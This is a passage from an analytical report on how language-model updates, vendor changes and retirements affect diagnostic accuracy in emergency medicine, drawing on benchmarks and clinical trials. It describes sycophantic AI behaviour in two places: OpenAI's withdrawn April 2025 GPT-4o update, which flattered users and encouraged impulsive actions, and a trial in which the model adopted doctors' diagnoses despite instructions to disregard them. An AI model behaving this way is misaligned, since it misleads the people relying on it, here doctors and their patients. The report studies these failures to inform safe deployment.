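Easy cases can reveal a serious decline between releases. If the old release got 97% of them right and the new one scored 85%, the new one would clearly be doing worse. But easy cases can't show improvement, because the old release already got nearly all of them right, and they can't reveal a decline confined to difficult patients.

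Medical exams often have the same limitation. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* reports that both models scored far above the 60% pass mark on a Polish gastroenterology exam, with no significant difference in accuracy. GPT-5 was right on only three questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Both models were overconfident, but GPT-5's stated confidence was significantly related to whether it was right, while the relationship for GPT-4o was weaker and not significant.

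Harder questions can show a clear difference between the same two generations. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a test built from 211 expert-confirmed mistakes that models had made in medical conversations. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each answered at least 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% or less for GPT-4o. Because the test consists entirely of known mistakes, it probably exaggerates the difference a doctor would notice with ordinary patients, but it does show a real difference that the exam scores did not.

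### When the newer release scores lower

A newer release can also do worse on a difficult test. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 1,407 cases built from reports published in the first half of 2025. Each case has several multiple-choice questions, some with scans or other images, that follow the patient from first assessment to long-term care. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did best, with a top score of 35.7%. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Flash.

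*LiveClin* takes two reversals among 26 models, in which a newer release scored lower than an older one, as a sign that general upgrades no longer bring automatic gains in medicine. The reversals show that a later date or a higher version number doesn't guarantee a better score, but two are too few to support the broader claim, especially when some of the newest models tested had the top scores. The scoring rule also magnifies small differences, because a model completes a case only if it answers every question correctly. Cases have 4.7 questions on average. If the questions were independent, a model that got 80% of them right would complete about 35% of the cases, and one that got 78% right would complete about 31%.

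Leakage, where test cases appear in a model's training data, can make a newer release look better than it is. A newer model's training data is usually more recent, so it may include test cases published after its predecessor was trained. In *LiveClin*, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases published before its training data ended, and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. *LiveClin* attributes the drop partly to leakage and partly to newer medical knowledge that the model lacked. A difference of that size could account for all of an apparent improvement between two releases.

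### Lost cases and gained cases

A lost case is one that the older version got right and the newer one gets wrong. A gained case is the reverse. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (gained cases − lost cases) / all cases

Suppose a hospital tests two releases on the same 100 cases, and accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. The newer release may have corrected four of the older release's errors and made no new ones, or corrected 16 and made 12 new ones. It could even have corrected all 30 errors and made 26 new ones. The hospital has to compare the releases case by case to learn which happened.

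In the Turkish cases, GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored 99% but missed different ones. The newer model, o3-mini, correctly diagnosed the patient with fluid in the lungs, which GPT-4o had not. But it missed a case of acute hepatitis that GPT-4o had diagnosed correctly, suggesting a gallstone in the bile duct instead.

New errors after an update matter more when the missed condition is dangerous. If an updated model diagnoses four more cases of reflux but misses an aortic dissection that the previous release caught, its accuracy goes up but the ED is less safe. In EDBench-CP, the most accurate Qwen model missed a greater number of dangerous conditions than an older Qwen model.

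Some lost cases come from run-to-run variation rather than the update. At the rate of variation measured for Doctorina, about seven cases in 100 would count as lost even if the model had not changed.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview on 70 published cases

Brodeur and colleagues published one of the few case-by-case comparisons of two releases on diagnosis. They gave o1-preview 70 *New England Journal* cases that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4. When a Bond score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, GPT-4 was correct on 51 cases (72.9%) and o1-preview on 62 (88.6%). o1-preview had the higher Bond score on 17 cases, GPT-4 had the higher score on five, and they tied on 48.

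The five cases on which GPT-4 did better are not necessarily lost cases, because a score that falls from 5 to 4 still counts as correct. Brodeur and colleagues do not give the number of lost cases, but readers can work it out from their significance test.

They used McNemar's test, which ignores the cases on which two models get the same result. With *g* gained cases and *l* lost ones, the usual version of the test calculates

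χ² = (|*g* − *l*| − 1)² / (*g* + *l*)

The number of correct cases rose from 51 with GPT-4 to 62 with o1-preview, so o1-preview gained 11 more cases than it lost. If it gained 14 and lost three, χ² is 100/17, or 5.9, and the *p*-value is 0.015, which matches the reported value. No other pair of numbers with a difference of 11 gives that result. This calculation implies that o1-preview got right 14 of the 19 cases GPT-4 had missed, but missed three of the 51 that GPT-4 had got right.

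That is a good update, but two features of the comparison may make it look better than it is. First, the cases appeared in 2021 and 2022. According to the list of models in the study by Wang and colleagues, the training data for early GPT-4 snapshots ended in September 2021, while o1-preview's ran until October 2023, so only the newer model's training data could have included most of these cases. The researchers' check for leakage included too few later cases to rule out an effect. Second, the GPT-4 scores came from an earlier round of grading, and graders often disagree about Bond scores, so one or two of the 17 changes could be due to grading.

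The improvement varied by task. On teaching cases, o1-preview got a perfect mark for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4. It was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the cannot-miss diagnoses in those cases. Nor was it significantly better on six older diagnostic vignettes, where it scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%.

On the six vignettes used to compare cannot-miss diagnoses, the estimated gain was 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from −19 to +28. This is not evidence that the models were equal, because the sample was small and scores were already near the maximum. The study can't show whether two years of development reduced the kind of error that matters most in an ED.

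### How many right answers an update can lose

Larger counts of lost cases come from outside medicine. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They ran each version once, choosing the top-scoring token at each step. The table shows their results on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question. The gained cases are calculated from the other figures.

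| Update | Change in accuracy | Lost, out of the older model's right answers | Share lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 | 29% | about 260 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 234 of 826 | 28% | about 290 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 | 29% | about 430 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 | 27% | about 520 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 | 25% | about 640 |

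The share of answers that changed from right to wrong was about the same after each update, even though one update made the model slightly worse overall and another made it much better. The updates differed mainly in how many answers changed from wrong to right.

Lucky guesses explain part of this loss. If Qwen 2.5 had guessed among ten options whenever it did not know the answer, about 195 of its 1,245 right answers would have been lucky. A successor that guessed again on those questions would get about 175 of them wrong, which is nearly half of the 365 right answers lost in the update. On school-level mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the successor got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen 2.5 had got right, or 2.6%.

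A model is less likely to guess correctly when it writes its own list of diagnoses than when it picks from ten options. The loss rate for diagnosis may therefore be closer to the 6% implied by the 70 journal cases than to 29%, but the evidence for this is limited.

Sheng and Lu's method can't distinguish a question on which the newer version really got worse from one the model already answered inconsistently. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) addressed this by running every question ten times on each version. Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8 points from version 2.5 to version 3 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. By Cacioli's criterion, the newer version was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254.

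The criterion counts a question as changed if the number of right answers out of ten differs by at least two. This is lenient, because a question with an unchanged 50% chance of a right answer would meet it about half the time. But most of Qwen's changes were far too large to be explained by chance. On half of the changed questions, the number of right answers rose or fell by at least nine out of ten, which means the model went from almost always right to almost always wrong, or the reverse.

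Cacioli also compared a single run of Llama 3 with a single run of Llama 3.1. This comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them were within the range of chance by his criterion. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably.

Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but improved in economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law but improved in the other three. An ED would want the same breakdown by complaint, since gains on chest pain could raise a model's average and hide losses on dizziness.

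### Losses in recent commercial models

Those Llama and Qwen models are small, and hospitals are unlikely to use them for diagnosis. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied six model families, including recent commercial releases. The models graded how relevant a search result was to a query on a scale from 0 to 3, and a grade was correct if it matched a human assessor's. This task is closer to grading diagnoses than to making them.

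Small updates introduced few new errors. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but they don't report how many individual grades changed between runs.

Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong, but that can't be right. Accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on the other, so GPT-5 Mini must have got more than a third of them wrong. The 28.0% makes sense as a share of all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong.

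This result depended heavily on the prompt. The grades above came from a single set of instructions. The researchers also tried a longer procedure, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions about each search result and software converts the answers into a grade. With this procedure, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini (45% versus 39% on the first set of queries). For small updates, however, the longer procedure usually led to more losses. A prompt that a hospital has refined for one release may work poorly with the next, even if the new model is more capable.

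The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini versions to find out why the newer ones misgraded cases that the older ones had graded correctly. With the simpler prompt, the most common cause was that the newer version relied on one keyword or detail and neglected the rest of the text, which accounted for 31% of these errors. With the longer procedure, 18% of the errors came from a final grade that contradicted sound reasoning. These percentages are approximate because the researchers checked only 50 of the explanations by hand.

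A similar error in an ED would be dropping pneumonia from the list of possible diagnoses because the patient's notes include "no fever". Tests on patients' notes are needed to find out whether updates to commercial models make diagnosis worse in this way.

### Predicting which cases an update will lose

If software could recognise a case that the older model would probably get right and the new one would get wrong, the hospital could send that case to the older model or warn the doctor when the doctor submits it. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify such cases. Some signals used one version alone, such as the probability the new model gave its chosen answer. Others compared the two versions, such as the probability that the old model would have written the new model's answer.

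Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lost case as riskier than a randomly chosen case that was not lost, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Among multiple-choice questions that the older model had got right, the new model's low confidence was a good warning of a loss, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions often added useful information. No signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped.

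In practice the signals would work less well, because a hospital doesn't know which new patients the older model would have diagnosed correctly. When the researchers included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong. Going back to the old version doesn't help with those questions.

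Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the older model, in three combinations of task and update. The signal based on comparing versions caught 27% to 31% of the lost cases. Accuracy clearly improved in only one combination, by 1.8 percentage points, or three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the older model's mistakes cancelled out the benefit or slightly outweighed it.

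Most hospitals couldn't use these signals with a commercial chatbot, because calculating them requires access to the model's internal scores. Sheng and Lu tested only open-weight models for this reason. To find the cases that the older version diagnosed correctly and the newer one gets wrong, a hospital would have to test both versions on patients whose diagnoses it already knows, before the vendor retires the older one.

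## Changes that the vendor does not announce

A hospital can compare two releases only if it knows that it has moved from one to the other. Sometimes it doesn't know, because the vendor has changed something without telling it. The chatbot's answers then change even though the hospital's prompt, its settings and the model name in its software stay the same.

### What can change while the hospital's settings stay the same

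The simplest cause is that the vendor points an alias at a different snapshot. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google recorded both switches in its changelog, where a programmer could have read about them, but a doctor using software built on the alias probably wouldn't have known.

A chatbot in a browser can change in more ways. Some chatbots have a router, software that chooses a model for each question, so a short note might go to a smaller, faster model than a long one would. Vendors also test new versions on some users. Before a launch, OpenAI gives promising new versions to a small number of ChatGPT users and studies how they react, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Two doctors in the same ED could therefore be using different models on the same day.

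The vendor can also change the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic first told users that it had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A fault then made the software repeatedly delete the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, Anthropic added a hidden instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one of its tests later showed that this lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic reversed each change within five weeks. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models through the API.

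A word limit like the one in Claude Code, a coding tool, could shorten a medical chatbot's differential diagnosis, possibly by leaving out the conditions at the end of the list.

A hospital that uses the API writes its own instructions, so it avoids most of these changes. It is still exposed to changes in safety filters, which are separate programs that check the text going into or coming out of a model. A tightened filter might start to block notes about overdoses or stab wounds even though the model was the same. The hospital is also exposed to faults in the computers that run the model.

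| What changes | Does calling a dated snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor points an alias at another snapshot | Yes |
| A router or a trial sends the question to another model | Usually, because the request names the model |
| The vendor edits the chatbot's hidden instructions or default settings | Mostly, because the hospital writes its own |
| The vendor changes a safety filter | Not necessarily |
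| The vendor's servers develop a fault | No |
| The vendor retires the model | No, and some vendors then send the request to a newer model |

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence that a chatbot's answers change over time is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which is now more than three years old. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, programming and medical exam questions. The results show how answers could change for a customer whose alias moved from the March snapshot to the June one. They don't show that either snapshot changed, because the paper compared two dated releases of each model.

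One task was to say whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4 got 97.6% of 500 numbers right in March and 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, which are numbers that aren't prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was composite, but neither was really checking. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability. They explained that a model gets its abilities mostly from its first, very expensive round of training,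 while the vendor regularly adjusts its behaviour with cheaper training afterwards.

Chen and colleagues then revised the study, adding 500 composite numbers of their own. On the revised test, GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified about 99% of the numbers as composite.

The March score of 84.0% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. If the March version again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. That is close to the share that are even or end in 5, so the model could apparently identify the composites that are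 recognisable from their last digit.

The June version mostly left out the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The revised result is therefore still mainly evidence of changed behaviour, and a different prompt might have restored the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is little comfort to customers whose prompts have stopped working. A hospital's doctors would likewise get worse answers until someone noticed and rewrote the prompt.

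### The medical exam and the broken programs

Accuracy changed less on questions from the US medical licensing exam, falling from 86.6% to 82.4% for GPT-4 and by 0.8 points for GPT-3.5. A much larger share of answers changed, at 12.2% for GPT-4 and 27.9% for GPT-3.5.

Some questions that the March version of GPT-4 answered correctly, the June version got wrong (losses), and some changed the other way (gains). Losses exceeded gains by 4.2% of all the questions, and the two together made up at most 12.2%. Losses were therefore between 4.2% and 8.2% of all the questions, and gains were at most 4.0%.

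Some of those changes were probably run-to-run variation. Chen and colleagues checked for this on an opinion survey, where 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. The update therefore accounted for most of the changes on the survey, but they report no repeat runs for the medical exam.

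Their programming task shows that an update can also cause trouble by changing the format of answers. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed these marks, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. The newer model wrote better programs, but a customer's software would have rejected most of them. If a hospital's software reads the first line of each answer as the leading diagnosis, an update that adds a polite opening sentence could break it in the same way.

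### Two medical tests repeated over several months

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, came across possible drift while building a tool for geneticists. Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2023) reported the work in a preprint, *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models*, which they updated with later runs and then published in *NEJM AI*. They gave GPT-4 models 72 scientific articles, each paired with a genetic variant. The models had to classify each article by whether it contained experimental evidence about the variant and, if so, whether that evidence suggested the variant was harmful.

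A research team had assumed that one run of its test would be enough, but ran it 29 times between December 2023 and February 2024 on three versions of GPT-4, with the temperature at 0. The results differed between runs on the same day and between days, and became steadier in the second half of January. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* reports both drift, meaning changes in performance over time, and inconsistency between consecutive runs.

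In the preprint, Aronson and colleagues are more cautious about the drift and say that ordinary run-to-run variation could explain it. Only two of their 22 runs on GPT-4 Turbo, the version they tested most, took place before 22 January, which is too few to separate drift from such variation.

The researchers also changed their own software around 18 January so that they could fix the seed, a number that controls the random draws. That change may have made the results steadier. It also let them record a "system fingerprint" for each run, a code meant to identify the set-up in which the model ran. The fingerprints were all identical, but there were none from December to compare them with. The researchers therefore can't show that the vendor changed anything.

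Its evidence of run-to-run variation is much stronger. Across the last 20 runs, the model found 92.2% of the articles that contained evidence, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between runs. When it called a variant benign, it was right 76.6% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. A team that ran the test only once could easily have got a far too optimistic figure.

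A study in the *European Journal of Radiology* has a similar weakness. Mitul Gupta of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues gave four chatbots the same 172 multiple-choice questions from a radiology training exam once a month for three months. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the chatbots' scores.

| | November 2023 | December 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 77% | 74% |
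| Google Bard | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Claude | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 58% | 62% |

GPT-4 got steadily worse while Claude got slightly better. *New Study Examines Short-Term Consistency of Large Language Models in Radiology* (Hall, 2024) reports that 24% of GPT-4's answers changed between November and December, and 15% between December and January.

Chance could explain much of this. GPT-4 got about nine fewer questions right in December than in November, and about 41 of its answers changed. If all 41 had switched between right and wrong at random, the standard deviation of the change in its score would be √41, or about 6.4 questions, so a loss of nine would not be surprising.

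The fall of about 22 questions for GPT-3.5 is harder to explain by chance. Even if half of all its answers had switched between right and wrong, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. However, this was the largest of eight month-to-month changes, and the largest of eight is more likely to be due to chance than a change chosen in advance. The news reports give only product names, so the cause could be a new snapshot, a new hidden instruction or chance.

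### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

Better evidence of unannounced change comes from vendors. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version that was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

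OpenAI's tests before the launch did not reveal the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

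Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A doctor who used ChatGPT on Friday, Monday morning and Wednesday could have had three different set-ups, all called GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not report any effect on medical answers, but the update could plausibly have had one. If a doctor writes that a patient's chest pain is "probably reflux" and asks for a second opinion, a more agreeable model may be more likely to put reflux first. The doctor would then be more confident in the diagnosis without having learned anything. The update changed the model in ChatGPT, so hospital software that called a dated snapshot should not have received it.

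### Anthropic's server faults of 2025

Using a dated snapshot would not have protected users from the faults that Anthropic reported in September 2025. Three separate faults in its computer systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software chose poorer output more often than it should have.

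The misrouting fault affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, that user's next requests were likely to go there too. As a result, some users got many poor answers while others got none.

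Anthropic's internal checks did not detect the faults at first, and the company found them only after many users had complained. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), it reported on 12 September that it had identified the causes and put fixes in place, and on 17 September that the incident was over.

Some users suspected Anthropic of weakening the model at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). There is no evidence against that, but the cause makes little difference to a hospital that is getting worse answers from the model.

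A year before these faults, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered complaints that Claude 3 had deteriorated. He said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he could see nowhere for drift to happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). He may well have been right about Claude 3, but in 2025 the software and machines around the model made the answers worse, which can happen even if the model file stays the same.

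Suppose a fault like the misrouting lowers diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 50% on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 percentage points. When researchers ran the unchanged clinical system Doctorina twice, the expected variation in its score was slightly larger, at 3.8 points per 100 cases, so a hospital could easily mistake such a fault for chance variation.

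None of these studies or vendor reports documents an effect on ED diagnosis. The researchers tested models on exam questions and genetics articles, and the vendors described general complaints and programming errors. The size of the risk to emergency patients is therefore unknown. Any effect would also be hard to document later, because doctors who use chatbots informally seldom record which model they used.

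### What vendors promise in late 2026

A hospital that uses a model snapshot needs to know how long it will remain available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. The notice period is at least three months for specialised variants and may be as short as two weeks for previews.

OpenAI has not always kept to six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. These models appear to be generally available, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period on its deprecation page. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which close on 11 December 2026.

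Anthropic now promises less notice before retiring a model than it used to. An older version of its *Model Deprecations* page offered six months for most models, while the current *Model deprecations* page offers 60 days. Claude Opus 4.5 is getting 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Anthropic also gives each new model a date before which it does not expect to retire it, usually a year after launch, but it calls these dates tentative.

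Hospitals that get Claude through another company's cloud service also need to check that service's retirement dates. Amazon, for example, sets its own schedule, and Anthropic tells cloud customers not to rely on it for email notice. The names of Anthropic's newest models, such as claude-opus-5-5, contain no date, so a hospital can't tell from the name alone whether it is calling a fixed snapshot.

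When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail, but Google's Gemini API often sends requests for a retired model to a newer one. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, with no earlier warning in its changelog. The older model had been on general release for only eight weeks.

Google gave somewhat more notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September it had said that it was not retiring its 2.5 models. On 2 November it announced that it would redirect requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, on 15 December after two weeks' notice.

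| | Notice in a recent case | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 months (GPT-4o snapshots) | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days (Claude Opus 4.5) | Fail |
| Google, Gemini API | 29 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Go to a newer model |

On Google's separate cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically return an error, according to the platform's documentation. This is probably safer for a hospital than automatic routing because, although the error interrupts the service, staff will notice it. With automatic routing, the software may keep working normally, and doctors won't know that they are getting diagnoses from a model that nobody at the hospital has tested.

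The vendors also change the settings that customers can control. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. A hospital that relies on a low temperature to keep answers consistent may have to change its software even if the model stays available.

These policies mostly cover how long a model will be available. They don't guarantee that its servers will work correctly or that its diagnoses will stay as good. OpenAI's and Anthropic's general retirement policies also don't give healthcare customers longer notice than anyone else. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. A hospital that wants this option, or longer notice in a healthcare product, should get it written into the contract.

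## How doctors perform when they use the model

What matters to a patient is the diagnosis the doctor settles on after reading the chatbot's answer. The chatbot's own accuracy is only one influence on that. Suppose that a doctor working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly, and a model 75. Both are right about 60 patients, only the doctor about 10, only the model about 15, and neither about the remaining 15. If the doctor then uses the model, the number of correct diagnoses is

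70 + 15*a* − 10*b*

where *a* is the share of the model's 15 possible corrections that the doctor accepts, and *b* is the share of the 10 correct diagnoses that the doctor gives up because the model disagrees.

| What the doctor does | *a* | *b* | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows the model | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| Accepts most corrections and few errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 |
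| Accepts few corrections and many errors | 0.2 | 0.5 | 68 |

The model is the same in every row. The formula leaves out patients whom the doctor and the model would each get wrong alone but might get right by working through the case together. It also shows why a better model may bring no benefit, because if the doctor ignores the model, the result stays at 70 however accurate the model becomes.

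### Two trials on the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. Only five were emergency physicians. Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own, which may explain part of the gap.

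Only two of the 19 points for each case depended on the final diagnosis, so these scores do not measure diagnostic accuracy. Fifteen points were for listing three plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, and the other two were for the next steps. A language model writes such lists more thoroughly than a doctor in a hurry, so the 92% is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 named the right disease.

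Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working with the model would help, using the same cases and scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 physicians, nearly all internists.

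The researchers randomly assigned doctors to two groups. In one, 27 doctors read the model's analysis before writing their own answers. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary references, then gave their answers to the model and could revise them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before the model | 82% |
| Doctors who read the model's analysis first | 85% |
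| Model alone | 87% |

According to the paper's abstract, the model alone scored 90%. This score is based on 30 answers and was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used the model.

The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later revised them, so their seven-point gain includes any improvement from just looking at the case again. The 85% comes from different doctors, so comparing it with the 75% avoids that problem. However, the doctors behind the 75% knew that help was coming and may have tried less hard on their first answers.

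The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who read the model's analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

GPT-4 alone had similar median scores in both trials, at 92% and 89.5%, but doctors clearly did better with it only in the later trial. Everett and colleagues attribute this improvement to the new way of working. That is plausible, but their doctors were also more used to such tools. About 9% of them had never used generative AI, while 16% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used ChatGPT.

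The order of work affected the model too. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not received them, and 48% of the time when it had, despite instructions to disregard them. This makes the model less useful as a second opinion when the doctor is wrong.

An update that makes the model more likely to agree with users, like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could make doctors' diagnoses worse without lowering the model's score on test notes that contain no diagnosis. Hospital software can reduce this risk by getting the model's analysis before sending the model the doctor's.

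### A simulation with doctors who had worked in EDs

*Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in South Korea with 118 doctors who had worked in an emergency department within the previous three years. Of these, 38% were specialists or trainees in emergency medicine. One group received diagnostic suggestions and the supporting evidence from Ask Avo, a commercial system that draws on clinical guidelines. A second group received only the suggestions, and a third worked without AI.

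The doctors diagnosed three written cases, one flare-up each of chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive lung disease and Crohn's disease. Emergency faculty rated the diagnoses from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.07 with the system and 3.99 without it.

That difference is tiny, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.046 suggests. Judging by the published figures, the calculation treated more than a thousand scores as independent, although they came from 118 people. The researchers also chose the three conditions from those the system covered, and two of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes it.

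Doctors who saw the system's suggestions agreed with it much more often than doctors who did not. The suggestions therefore changed what doctors wrote far more than they improved it. Showing doctors the evidence did not significantly change how much they trusted the system or how willing they were to accept its advice.

### The Shaked system in Haifa

Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, has tested Shaked, a system that runs on several language models, in a working ED. Shaked reads each patient's record, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and sends alerts about patients who may deteriorate. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that the hospital introduced Shaked safely in a pilot, but doctors' use of it fell steadily over four weeks.

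The pilot was a stage 1 evaluation under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early studies of AI in live care. Such studies can reveal obvious dangers but not rare ones. If the system seriously harmed none of 1,000 ED patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.3%. The AHRQ review estimates that emergency misdiagnosis already causes serious harm at that same rate.

Any benefit falls when doctors use the model less, even though the model has not changed. If a system improves the diagnosis in four of every 100 visits in which doctors consult it, and they consult it in three-quarters of visits, it helps three patients in 100. If they consult it in a quarter of visits, it helps one. How much benefit Rambam lost depends on why the doctors stopped consulting the model. They may have found that the advice seldom contained anything new, or they may have been too busy to read advice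 that would have helped.

Doctors' use of a model doesn't always fall like this. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, including emergency medicine. Eighteen used the model daily and five gave up after trying it. For most of the month, the model only retrieved information from patients' documents, which doctors may find useful more readily than a suggested diagnosis.

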